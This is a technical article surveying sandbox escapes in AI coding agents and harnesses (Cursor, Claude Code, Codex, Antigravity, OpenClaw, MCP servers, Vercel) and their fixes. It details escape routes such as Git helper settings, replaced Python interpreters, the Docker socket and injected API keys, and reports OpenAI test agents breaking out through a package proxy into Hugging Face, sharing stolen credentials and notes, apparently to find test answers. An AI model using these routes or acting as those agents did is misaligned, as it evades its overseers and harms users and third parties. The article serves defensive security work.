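A sandboxed process, such as a test server the agent left in the background, may still be running between the check and the write. If it replaces a folder on the path with a link during that time, the program writes to a location it never approved. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Checking twice shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

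A program can close this gap by opening the file first, without changing it, and then checking which file it opened. The program keeps that same file open even if the path later points to a different one. On Linux, a program can also combine the two steps by asking the kernel to open the file only if its path stays within a given folder.

A broader solution is to write the file from inside the sandbox. The operating system then applies the sandbox's limits to the actual file at the time of the write, so an attacker can't use a link to get around them. Running all of Claude Code in Anthropic's sandbox runtime does this.

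### Metadata that Git finds somewhere else

Git keeps a repository's history and settings in a metadata folder, usually called `.git`. These settings can name programs for Git to run, including a helper that lists which files have changed so that Git doesn't have to scan them all.

However, the metadata folder can have another name, and `.git` can be a small file that points to it. Git uses these pointer files for worktrees, which let a developer have several branches of a repository open in separate folders.

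Cursor's macOS sandbox blocked writes to any path ending in `.git/config`. Cohen (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4*, showed that a sandboxed agent could avoid this block by creating a repository with its metadata stored under a different name, then naming a helper program in the repository's settings. Cursor's Git extension, which runs outside the sandbox, detected the new repository and ran Git to check its status. Git then started the helper program with the user's full rights, without prompting them.

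Cursor had already fixed a simpler flaw of this type. Before version 2.5, an agent could write to poorly protected settings under `.git`, including Git hooks, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026).

Cohen proposes that the sandbox find the actual Git metadata folder and protect it. Codex does something similar when `.git` is a pointer file. But a list of protected folders made in advance, like the one in Anthropic's runtime on Linux, can miss a repository that a command creates later. A Seatbelt rule that matches paths can't locate the metadata folder, because it doesn't read the pointer file.

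Cohen's other proposal is for the Git extension to turn off helper programs while it inspects a new repository, or to ask the user before trusting one. This is probably more dependable, since it works wherever the metadata is. Turning the helper off has little downside, because Git only has to scan the files itself.

Rules based on file names can also block too much. In *Sandboxing blocks access to the .git file of a git worktree*, a Cursor user reports that the sandbox wouldn't let Git read the worktree's `.git` pointer file, so every Git command in the worktree failed. *Antigravity sandbox blocks uv cache sentinel `.git`, causing `uv run` failures* reports that Google's sandbox blocked a harmless marker file named `.git`, which stopped the Python tool uv from working.

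Hiding a file by its path has a similar weakness. *Sandbox .cursorignore bypass* reports that Cursor hid a file the user had excluded from the agent, but that the agent could still read the committed copy in Git's storage. Each of the three reports comes from a single user, but they are all consistent with how Git works.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), Claude Code allowed a Git worktree to be named `.git`, the name Git normally uses for metadata, and let a session move to worktrees outside the area covered by the sandbox. An attacker could combine the resulting confusion between directories with links and Git's helper setting to overwrite files in the user's home directory. Code planted there could then run outside the sandbox.

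The attack worked only if the user cloned a malicious repository containing a prompt injection and ran Claude Code on it. The flaw affected versions from 2.1.38 until the fix in 2.1.163. That range includes 2.1.64, which fixed the earlier link flaw, so that fix evidently didn't protect the worktree code. When several parts of a program write files, each needs its own correct check unless the operating system confines them all.

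Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the setup step of Cursor's worktree feature ran a command supplied by the repository. That step always turned the sandbox off, even if the user had asked for sandboxing. Cursor fixed the flaw within three days, but the bug report was closed as merely informative.

### A Python interpreter that Cursor ran automatically

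Cursor's sandbox let the agent write to Python virtual environments because agents routinely create them and install libraries in them. Better path checks wouldn't have prevented the flaw in how Cursor handled Python, because the agent changed only files it was allowed to change.

Cursor comes with Microsoft's Python extension, which searches the workspace for virtual environments and runs each interpreter it finds to learn its version and location. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that an agent could replace an interpreter with its own program, which the extension then ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions.

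The search runs when the developer opens or reloads the workspace and when someone creates a new environment, so an attacker may not have to wait for a restart. Developers usually exclude virtual environments from version control, so a review of the agent's changes might not reveal an altered interpreter.

Blocking writes to folders with the usual names for virtual environments would not be enough, because the extension recognises an environment by the files inside it, whatever the folder is called. Lisichkin confirmed this with two folders named as if they held cached data and build output.

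He suggests either turning off the automatic search or preventing sandboxed commands from creating or changing the files that make up an environment. Without the search, developers would have to choose an interpreter themselves. Restricting those files would be more disruptive, because an agent often has to set up an environment before it can run a Python project.

Cohen and colleagues recommend running helpers under the same policy as the agent wherever possible. That would suit this case well because an interpreter needs neither network access nor permission to change files to report its version. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) lists Cursor 3.1.2 as the fix but doesn't identify which approach the company took.

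### Whether the sandbox held

The Next Web wrote that Pillar's researchers escaped the sandboxes "without ever breaking them". Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* likewise describes a trust problem rather than a classic sandbox escape. That is a fair account of the interpreter flaw, in which the operating system enforced the limits it had been given. But whether the sandbox did its job depends on what the vendor had promised.

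In October 2025, Anthropic said its sandbox would block changes to files outside the working directory, and that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Its security documentation says that Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders unless the user gives permission. CVE-2026-39861 contradicted these claims, because an injected instruction could lead to a write outside the workspace without the user's permission. NVD calls this a sandbox escape.

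By October 2026, Anthropic promised only to sandbox shell commands. The sandbox worked as promised in CVE-2026-39861, because the sandboxed command did not itself write outside the workspace. But the permission rules failed, because Claude Code should have asked before its own process wrote there.

Cursor's rule against writing to `.git/config` suggests the company meant to stop agents from choosing programs for Git to run. Renaming the metadata folder bypassed that protection. The interpreter flaw is less clear-cut, because there is no sign that Cursor tried to protect virtual environments. Still, the sandbox was the reason users could let the agent run commands without approving each one, so they could reasonably expect that those commands wouldn't gain full access to the machine.

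Pillar Security proposes asking whether anything outside the sandbox will later trust a file enough to execute it. Taken literally, that criterion would rule out most of what a coding agent writes, since developers eventually run the code they asked for. It makes more sense to distinguish code that a developer chooses to run from code that another program runs automatically. A developer can review a test before running it, or run it in a container, but has no such chance if opening a folder makes the editor immediately run a program the agent left there.

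To make this distinction, an editor would need to know where each file came from. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent, and requiring approval when an agent changes anything that runs automatically. The Python extension could then ignore an interpreter that the agent had altered. But the records would be hard to keep accurate, because a single installation command can write thousands of files, and the user and the agent may both edit the same file.

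Pillar's own product records what the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it and whether code then ran. These records could reveal an attack that nobody had anticipated. But if the product only records the execution, the attacker's program may already have copied the developer's keys by the time anyone sees the alert.

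## Plugins and MCP servers started as subprocesses

Cursor's Python extension ran each interpreter only long enough to check its version. A local MCP server is also a program that starts because a file names it, but it usually keeps running for the whole session and carries out the model's tool calls.

### From a configuration entry to a running server

Many harnesses read their list of MCP servers from a file with entries like this one, for an imaginary server that searches a user's notes:

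```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["/home/ana/tools/notes_server.py"],
      "env": { "NOTES_DIR": "/home/ana/notes" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first two settings name the program and its arguments, and the third adds an environment variable. The harness and the server then communicate over stdio, the standard input and output streams that every process has. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines the message format. In a typical session:

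1. The harness starts the command as a subprocess and connects to its input and output.
2. It asks the server which tools it offers, and puts their names and descriptions into the model's context.
3. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness writes a one-line message to the server's input.
4. The server does the work in its own process, writes a one-line reply and waits for the next message.

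Like any other subprocess, the server runs with the user's identity and, by default, inherits the harness's environment variables. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox"; the SDK is the library developers use to build clients and servers. Anyone who wants a server to have fewer rights than the harness must restrict it themselves.

The shell sandbox doesn't cover an MCP server, because the harness starts the server separately, often before the model runs any command. If the sandbox hides the developer's SSH keys, the model can't print them with a shell command, but it may be able to read them through a server that has a file-reading tool.

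### Editing an entry can run a program

Anyone who can change the `command` setting can choose a program that will run with the user's rights the next time the harness loads the configuration file. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists malicious start-up commands among the main threats to local servers. It requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the whole command and get the user's approval before running it. It recommends running the server in a sandbox but doesn't require this.

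The approval step doesn't help if a sandboxed script can edit the configuration file directly, so Claude Code's shell sandbox blocks writes to that file.

The harness can't confirm that a program is an MCP server without running it. Saleme points out in a developer forum post, *Anthropic says MCP command execution is expected behavior*, that a malicious command has already run by the time the opening exchange of messages fails. Saleme also reports that the security company OX Security filed 10 CVEs across the MCP ecosystem, and that Anthropic replied that stdio servers are meant to work this way.

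Anthropic's reported answer is reasonable as a description of the protocol, since a launcher has to run some command to start a server. But every product must then control who can set that command. Some products start servers on request through a separate proxy service. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the client's web interface could send requests to such a proxy and have it run any program on the machine.

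An attacker who can't change the entry may be able to change the program it names. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli et al., 2026) reports this problem in RedAmon, an agent that tests computer systems for weaknesses. RedAmon's container could write to the host folder that held its MCP servers' source code. Code planted there survived when the user deleted the container, and it ran inside the next one. It never ran on the host, so the attacker gained persistence but no additional rights. Sharing the folder as read-only should prevent this.

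A malicious remote server can also attack the program that connects to it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the client program mcp-remote. The client trusted a login address supplied by the server, and part of that address could run as a shell command. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires clients to accept only ordinary web addresses and open them without a shell. *MCP-38* classifies the flaw as a sandbox escape, but the attacker would gain only the rights that mcp-remote already had. If mcp-remote ran in a sandbox, the attacker would still need a separate way to escape it.

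### When only the server checks the path

An MCP client can give a server a list of folders to work in, but the protocol relies on the server or the host to enforce that limit. Without a sandbox, keeping the server out of the user's other files depends on the server's own checks.

The reference filesystem server, which gives a model access to folders chosen by the user, had such a check. It compared only the beginning of a path with the allowed folder (CVE-2025-53110), so permission to use `notes` also covered a neighbouring folder called `notes-private`. Comparing whole folder names fixes this but doesn't catch symbolic links, and the same server also had a symbolic-link flaw in 2025. The server needs the same precautions with links as Claude Code's editing tools.

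A separate *Security Policy* for the reference servers describes them as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions". That seems a fair description of their purpose, but someone who copies a configuration entry from a tutorial may never see the warning.

A later flaw, CVE-2026-27735, affected Anthropic's Git server. The tool that stages files for a commit didn't check that they were inside the repository, so it could stage a file from elsewhere on the disk. Another tool could then show the file's contents to the model. A user asked to approve these two calls would see ordinary Git operations. Adding the missing check would fix the flaw.

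Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, call this problem filesystem capability laundering. Let Reach(t) be everything that tool t can read or write when an attacker influences its arguments, and B(t) the access justified by the tool's description and the way the user has deployed it. The tool has the problem if

Reach(t) ⊈ B(t).

The hard part is determining B(t), because developers rarely write it down. A general file tool may have good reason to open any path, whereas a tool for one Git repository doesn't. Huang and colleagues built software that estimates B(t) from the server's launch settings, tool descriptions and source code, with a language model drafting the policy. The software then ran three tests on each suspected flaw:

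- Without a sandbox, the malicious request had to reveal a planted file.
- With a sandbox enforcing the estimated policy, a normal request had to work.
- With the same sandbox, the malicious request had to fail.

The researchers catalogued 21,097 servers and classified 4,806 of them. Of those, 787 (16.4%) could access files even though their main purpose was something else. Many probably have a good reason. For example, a server that stores an agent's memories has to save them somewhere. The three tests confirmed 150 vulnerable cases.

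In each of the 150 cases, a fairly simple policy could block the leak without breaking the normal request. The cases don't show how common such flaws are, because the software selected promising candidates for testing. Nor do they show how often a sandbox would stop an attack, because a case counted only if the sandbox stopped it. The tests assumed that the agent would make the malicious call, so they didn't measure how easily an attacker could persuade it to.

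### Cowork's servers moved to the host

The first version of Cowork ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic later moved them to the host, where its Claude Desktop app already ran them. The company found the servers harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the virtual machine could break the servers' dependencies. Some servers also couldn't run there because they had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases.

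Moving those servers to the host removed the limits the virtual machine had placed on them. Inside the virtual machine, a server could access only the folder the user had chosen and Cowork's own `.claude` folder. On the host, it can by default read whatever the user can and connect directly to the network. Anthropic leaves it to administrators to decide which local servers, if any, to enable.

The move didn't affect remote servers, which run on other people's machines. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) likewise places stdio servers within the host's trust boundary but says remote servers need the access controls of an ordinary web service.

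Anthropic says that tool calls in Cowork and Claude Code pass through proxies, which enforce file and network policy and can inspect results before they reach the model. The proxies could stop a harmful request to a benign server, but they wouldn't stop a malicious server from reading files on its own, because it doesn't need a tool call to do that.

The need to reach local programs is the strongest of Anthropic's three reasons, but it applies only to some servers. The other servers could have stayed in the virtual machine if Anthropic had accepted the maintenance work. A process-level sandbox on the host is another option, because its policy could allow a connection to one database while blocking access to the user's other files.

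### OpenClaw and two attempts to contain it

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, contain written instructions for the model and sometimes programs. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that code in a skill runs with the agent's full permissions. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, so a skill can generally do anything the user can.

Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw had more than 100 CVEs, five of them critical, by May 2026, about six months after its release. All 16 attacks they tried against it succeeded. Popular software attracts more scrutiny, so the CVE count alone doesn't prove that OpenClaw is less secure than its rivals.

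IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation of OpenClaw. It runs tools in WebAssembly, a program format in which code can do only what the surrounding program allows. The tools can access only files in the workspace and approved web addresses. These limits don't apply to tools that come through an MCP server.

Compatibility probably explains the exception. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a tool for testing MCP servers, which uses WebAssembly for programs built to support it. Existing stdio servers run as ordinary native programs, and the paper recommends putting untrusted ones in Docker or bubblewrap. Without a similar sandbox, an ordinary MCP server added to IronClaw runs outside the product's main protection.

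Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an unmodified copy of OpenClaw in a container, with a gateway that filters network traffic. The agent can't change its own configuration or read credentials directly. Any plugin or server it starts in the container inherits the same limits, so NemoClaw doesn't need a separate rule for each way of starting a tool.

The table shows some of the results from Pirch and colleagues. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

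| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the agent's own code | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Collect stored credentials | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Change the agent's configuration | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |
| Have one skill read another's private log | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded |
| Have a skill download and run more code | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded |

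Seven of the 16 attacks succeeded against IronClaw and 11 against NemoClaw. The totals are hard to compare, partly because some attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, which has fewer features. NemoClaw protected the agent's code and configuration well, but did a poor job of separating the skills and users inside the container. The totals overstate how much NemoClaw's failures matter to someone mainly worried about the files on their laptop, but the failures matter more to a company whose staff share one agent.

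IronClaw's exception for MCP could make its configuration flaw especially serious. If an attacker could use the flaw to add a server entry, the new program would run outside the WebAssembly sandbox.

### A tool on the wrong side in AIRecon

Pasquini and colleagues also examined AIRecon, another agent for security testing. AIRecon ran shell commands in a worker container, while its harness, which the researchers call the orchestrator, ran on the host. But one of the model's tools ran Python code on the orchestrator instead of in the container.

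The container could also contact the orchestrator, which accepted its requests as if they came from the user. An attacker who had taken over the container could therefore ask the model to run arbitrary code on the host with AIRecon's Python tool, without exploiting a flaw in the container itself. Antigravity's file-search tool had a similar problem, because it ran before the editor applied Secure Mode.

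Pasquini and colleagues propose assuming that an attacker already controls the worker:

- The orchestrator should run as few tools as possible and leave other computation to the worker.
- The worker should hold no secrets and should have no access to the interface through which the user controls the orchestrator.
- Commands, their output and finished files should travel through narrow channels instead of a shared folder.

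Some tools need more rights than an ordinary worker should have. For example, a port scanner may need low-level access to the network. One proposal is to give it a separate container and let the model choose only from a fixed set of options, excluding any that run scripts. Arbitrary code would stay in the less privileged worker.

This works well for a port scanner because its developers know in advance which options people need. It would be much more work for a large collection of MCP servers written by strangers. Some tools, such as Cowork's database connectors, have to reach the host, so a harness sometimes has to run them there. It can still limit each one to the service it needs.

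The researchers gained some form of access to the host in 10 of the 12 security-testing agents they examined. Three of those 10 had no operating-system sandbox to escape. Most of the researchers work for Cracken, which sells a competing security-testing platform, but the design error in AIRecon is clear from how the tool worked.

### One sandbox per plugin, session or trust level

A developer who confines plugins also has to decide which ones should share a sandbox. Jiang and colleagues set out three options: a sandbox for each skill, one for the whole session, or different sandboxes for different levels of trust. The same choice applies to MCP servers.

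A single sandbox for the session is the easiest to set up, but its policy has to cover everything that any plugin needs. If plugin i needs the rights Rᵢ, then every plugin gets

R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ.

Suppose a calendar plugin needs a login token and a weather plugin needs internet access. If they share a sandbox, the weather plugin can read the token and send it over the internet, even though neither plugin needs both permissions. In NemoClaw's results, one skill could similarly read another's private log.

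If each plugin has its own sandbox, plugin i gets only Rᵢ. Somebody has to write each policy and update it when the plugin changes, and plugins that exchange files need an explicit way to do so. Software like Huang and colleagues' could draft the policies, but theirs tested each policy on a normal request for one tool, so a drafted policy might still break something the plugin does only occasionally.

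Grouping plugins by trust reduces the number of policies. Jiang and colleagues propose four levels. At the lowest, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second, the agent can also read the skill's instructions. At the third, the skill can act, either with the user's approval for each action or inside a tight sandbox. At the fourth, it can act without approval within limits set in advance. Untrusted skills would start at the lowest level, and the harness would control promotion so a skill couldn't promote itself.

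The researchers propose promoting a skill after repeated good behaviour and demoting it after one violation. But a malicious skill could behave well until its promotion, then steal credentials before anyone noticed the violation. Trust levels also don't determine which files a plugin needs. A trusted weather plugin still has no use for the calendar token. For someone with only a few plugins, a separate policy for each is probably worth the effort, with the trust level used to set how closely each plugin is supervised.

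None of these arrangements separates the plugins inside the model's context. A server's tool descriptions enter that context as soon as the harness loads them. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) warns that a malicious server can hide instructions there and influence the model before anyone uses its tools. The server could get the model to read a file through a different server and pass the contents back, even though each server stays inside its own sandbox.

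### What auditing the code leaves unchecked

Anthropic argues that local tools have an advantage over remote ones because users can read the code and pin the version, while the operator of a remote tool can change it after approval. That advantage holds only if the program users run is the one they audited. A start-up command that fetches the latest release can run unaudited code. A skill can also download more code after installation, as Pirch and colleagues demonstrated against OpenClaw and NemoClaw.

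An audit can also miss dangerous code that is already present. OpenClaw's security checker looked for one dangerous kind of function call but detected it only when it was formatted in a particular way.

A skill's written instructions can be as dangerous as its code. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers uploaded malicious skills to OpenClaw's public registry, and researchers identified 1,184 of them. The skills stole API keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency, among other things, and 91% contained prompt injections. OpenClaw responded by having the malware-scanning service VirusTotal check published skills. Jiang and colleagues note that such scanners can miss a malicious skill if the harmful part is a plain-language instruction to the agent or the user.

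Newer auditing tools have a language model read those instructions. One raised no false alarms on legitimate skills when its developers tested it on 39 cases, including four malicious ones that VirusTotal had passed. This test is too small to show how the tool would perform on a registry with thousands of skills, especially if attackers start writing instructions aimed at the auditing model.

Code that isn't malicious can still give an attacker too much access. Anthropic's Git server, for example, lacked a check, which exposed files outside the repository. Even a connector with no flaws can bring in harmful data. Anthropic's example is a GitHub connector that passes a malware check and then loads a README file containing a prompt injection. Restricting the connector's rights, such as giving it read-only access to a database, can limit the damage. Anthropic also recommends inspecting tool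 results before they reach the model, because if the agent later leaks data, the log will contain only a successful, authorised call.

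## Services reachable from inside the sandbox

A sandboxed process can send requests to services running outside the sandbox. These services act on requests with their own rights, so the process can indirectly use some of the rights of every service it can reach. The planted hooks and altered interpreters took effect only when a program outside the sandbox later ran them, whereas a process that can reach a service can request an action directly.

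Let P be everything the sandbox allows a process to do by itself, and R(s) everything that a service s can do. If the process can reach services s₁ to sₙ, then the most it could achieve is

P ∪ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ).

A carefully designed service offers its callers only a small part of R(s). The process gets far more if the service carries out any request, or if the process exploits a flaw to take the service over. If the service can reach other services, their rights have to be added too.

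### Docker as a second way to run commands

Docker's command-line program only passes requests through a Unix socket to a background service, the Docker daemon. The daemon normally runs as root on Linux, and a caller can have it start a container that mounts any folder on the host. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) therefore treats access to the socket as root access, and notes that, according to Docker's own documentation, only trusted users should be allowed to control the daemon.

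On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs containers in a virtual machine and shares the user's files with it. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that sandboxed commands in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could use Docker to read and change everything in the user's home directory, including shell startup files.

All three sandboxes used profiles that blocked everything not expressly allowed. The profiles stopped the agent's own processes from writing outside the workspace, but they did not restrict what Docker wrote.

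The attack required Docker Desktop and a sandbox with network access turned on. Many developers probably turn on network access without thinking about Docker. But macOS treats connecting to a local socket as a network operation, so turning on network access to download libraries could also have given the agent access to the Docker daemon. For Cursor, NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* also lists having the Dev Containers command-line tool installed as a condition.

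Lisichkin reports a different answer from each vendor:

- **Cursor** agreed that the sandbox shouldn't expose Docker, rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it.
- **OpenAI** agreed that Codex wasn't meant to behave this way and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to assign a CVE. It said that its current permissions model sends access to Unix sockets through the network proxy, which refuses any socket the user hasn't allowed.
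- **The Gemini CLI team** said it wasn't a bug, because the documentation describes the risk.

Lisichkin's test of Codex used the older `workspace-write` mode with network access on. In that mode, commands bypass the proxy unless the user turns it on separately. OpenAI's answer may be right for its newer permission profiles, but it doesn't clearly apply to people who still use the old settings.

The Gemini CLI team's answer would be reasonable for a user who had deliberately connected the agent to Docker, but someone who only wanted to download a library has less reason to look for a warning about their home directory. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code's `allowUnixSockets` setting, but there the user has to allow the Docker socket by name. In July 2026, the sandboxing tool AI-Jail made Docker access opt-in, and users now see a warning when they enable it.

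Lisichkin recommends stronger containment in the long term, such as gVisor. This would help against flaws in the host's kernel, but it wouldn't fix the Docker problem by itself, because even a virtual machine has the same vulnerability if it can reach the host's Docker socket.

### Antigravity allowed whatever it hadn't forbidden

Antigravity's macOS sandbox had the opposite default. Its Seatbelt profile allowed every operation except those on a list of forbidden ones. To block every dangerous operation, Google's developers would have had to think of them all, including any that Apple adds to macOS later.

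The profile let commands contact Launch Services, the service macOS uses to open files and applications. A program started by Launch Services doesn't inherit the sandbox of the process that requested it. As a safeguard, macOS tags files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services won't run a tagged program.

Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, got around the tag with a variant of a macOS flaw that Apple had patched in 2023. Apple's patch relied on denying sandboxed processes certain operations, but Antigravity's profile still allowed them. This let Lisichkin run a program on the host with the user's full rights.

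The attack worked only with Secure Mode off, the terminal sandbox on and commands set to run without approval. Secure Mode is on by default, which limited how many people the flaw affected. But Lisichkin argues that the users most at risk had turned on the sandbox so they could stop worrying about each command.

Adding the missing operations to D would stop this particular attack. Lisichkin would rather replace the profile with one that forbids everything by default, but admits that this is tedious. Developers can spend a week tracking down hangs caused by a system service they forgot to allow. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI had adopted such profiles despite the work, and this closed the route through Launch Services. The Docker finding shows that developers still have to examine each service they allow.

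### An approved domain and an attacker's account

Sandboxed code can also gain rights through services on the internet. Cowork's sandbox let code contact only approved domains, which had to include `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API.

According to Anthropic, an outside researcher reported that an attacker could use this domain to steal files. The attacker placed a file in the user's workspace containing hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The egress proxy checked the upload's destination and let it through because the domain was approved.

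Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could talk to. It now calls each entry a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function the domain offers. In this case, permission to contact the API included permission to upload files to anyone's account.

The company added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts and reads traffic to its API. If h is the host that a request goes to, k the credential it carries and A the list of approved hosts, the old rule was h ∈ A. For its own API, Anthropic now also requires

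k = the token issued to this session.

The proxy rejects requests that carry an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch from another address, which might have opened a second way out of the sandbox.

Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's, so they would accept an attacker's key as valid. But presumably, code with full control of the virtual machine could tamper with the proxy, whereas a check on the host would be harder to reach.

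The same problem can arise with any approved site where strangers can open accounts. A developer may allow GitHub so that an agent can download code, but an attacker can have an account there too. Unlike Anthropic, the developer can't issue session tokens for GitHub, so they would need a proxy that recognises which credentials belong to the user.

### OpenAI's package proxy

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

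The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection. The agents installed software through OpenAI's self-hosted copy of JFrog Artifactory, a package proxy that downloads libraries from the internet and passes them on. They exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to send their own requests to the internet, then used exposed login tokens and further flaws to get into Hugging Face, apparently to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

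OpenAI's direct network controls blocked one agent from connecting to the internet even after it had gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access only so that it could download packages. Evidently nothing outside Artifactory limited its connections to package downloads.

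GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that people usually judge each allowlist entry by what data could leave through it, but should also ask what a workload could reach if it took over the service. By that standard, OpenAI's sandboxes had as much internet access as Artifactory did.

The proxy also connected sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, which let them upload files as well as download packages. From May, agents used this access to leave notes for each other, and later to share stolen credentials and ways of getting online. Any service that stores what one sandbox sends and shows it to another creates a channel between them, even if neither can reach the internet.

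OpenAI had already tried to repair Artifactory before the break-in. After an outage on 4 July, its responders discovered that agents had taken administrator rights over the service. The responders rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes they knew about. Agents used the rebuilt service to reach the internet again less than 48 hours after it came online.

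After the repair, untrusted code could still interact with a complicated program that could reach the whole internet, so one more unknown flaw in that program was enough to let the code reach it too. The program, Artifactory, had several such flaws. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a later version list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached service for specific needs. It also requires separate network limits around the sandbox and the wider cluster, so a single failure shouldn't open a way out.

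An ordinary coding session is unlikely to go this way. The test asked the models to exploit software, and OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, Codex's production harness and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. But a malicious library in a build, or a model following a malicious instruction, could attack a package proxy in the same way.

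### Vercel's filter and a server that made the request

Vercel Sandbox is a cloud service that runs code in small virtual machines. Customers can list the domains that the code may contact, and the service blocks all others. It also supports rules based on network addresses for older systems that don't use TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation calls the feature a critical tool for preventing data exfiltration.

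In October 2026, the security start-up AIR published a way around the sandbox's network restrictions. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that code in the sandbox could send a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. While checking the certificate, that server contacted an address the attacker had chosen and passed on data from the sandbox, so the sandbox itself never connected to a forbidden destination.

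This is possible because a certificate can include web addresses where a server can look up more information about it. A filter on the sandbox's connections can't control a connection made by somebody else's server, so the problem probably isn't unique to Vercel, although AIR demonstrated it on Vercel's product.

AIR told Vercel about the flaw, and AIR's co-founder said Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to patch it. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. AIR sells security for AI systems, so its claim that the leak is very hard to patch deserves some caution until Vercel explains its side.

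Vercel had already warned about this kind of failure. In announcing a $1 million challenge to hackers, Vercel said that isolation depends on both the virtual machine and the network controls. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* lists other ways that network controls fail:

- The sandbox has no internet access but can still look up domain names. Each lookup can carry a little data to whoever runs the servers for that domain.
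- An administrator leaves the allowlist empty to block everything, and the software takes this to mean that there are no restrictions.
- Two parts of the system read the same hostname differently, so one approves a destination and the other connects somewhere else.
- The sandbox trusts a package service that can reach further than it can, as happened at OpenAI.

Careful testing should find the second and third. The first is easy to overlook because looking up a name doesn't feel like sending data.

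### What a hostname filter can know

A program opening an HTTPS connection sends the proxy the name of the host. After that, TLS encrypts almost everything. Without decrypting the connection, the proxy can see the name the program gave, the network address behind it, and the amount and timing of data sent in each direction, but not the page requested, the credential or the contents.

A program can sometimes use domain fronting to reach a host that the proxy has not approved. It gives the proxy an approved name, then asks for the other host inside the encrypted connection. If the same company hosts both sites, its servers may deliver the request to the second one.

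| What the proxy needs to know | Without decrypting | With decrypting |
|---|---|---|
| Which host the program names | Yes | Yes |
| Which host the encrypted request names | No | Yes |
| Whose account the request uses | No | Yes, if the proxy recognises the credential |
| Whether the program is uploading a file | It can only guess from the amount of data | Usually |
| What the server will do afterwards | No | No |

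Decrypting traffic would have let the proxy read the attacker's key in the Cowork leak. It might also help against AIR's attack if the certificate is used to set up the encrypted connection, because the proxy makes its own connection to the server and doesn't have to pass the certificate on. But the proxy can't monitor what an approved server does after receiving a request.

To inspect encrypted traffic, the proxy has to impersonate each website. Programs check that a website's certificate is signed by an authority they trust. The proxy creates its own certificate authority, signs a certificate for each site a program visits, and reads the traffic before encrypting it again for the real site. Someone has to install the authority's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the certificates it signs.

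Some programs reject the proxy's certificates anyway, because they keep their own list of trusted authorities. On macOS, tools such as `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` may also fail to verify certificates inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic advises running them outside the sandbox or, for users with an inspecting proxy, turning on `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`. Getting inspection to work can therefore mean relaxing another part of the network limits.

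The proxy also becomes a valuable target. It can read every password and token that passes through it, and anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate any website to programs that trust that key. Cloudflare (2026) keeps the private key outside the sandbox and creates a separate, temporary certificate authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key would work against only one of them.

Even after decrypting a request, a proxy may not detect stolen data, because a program can encrypt a file before uploading it. Checking whose account a request uses is easier and more reliable than deciding whether its contents are secret.

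### Reducing what each service can lend

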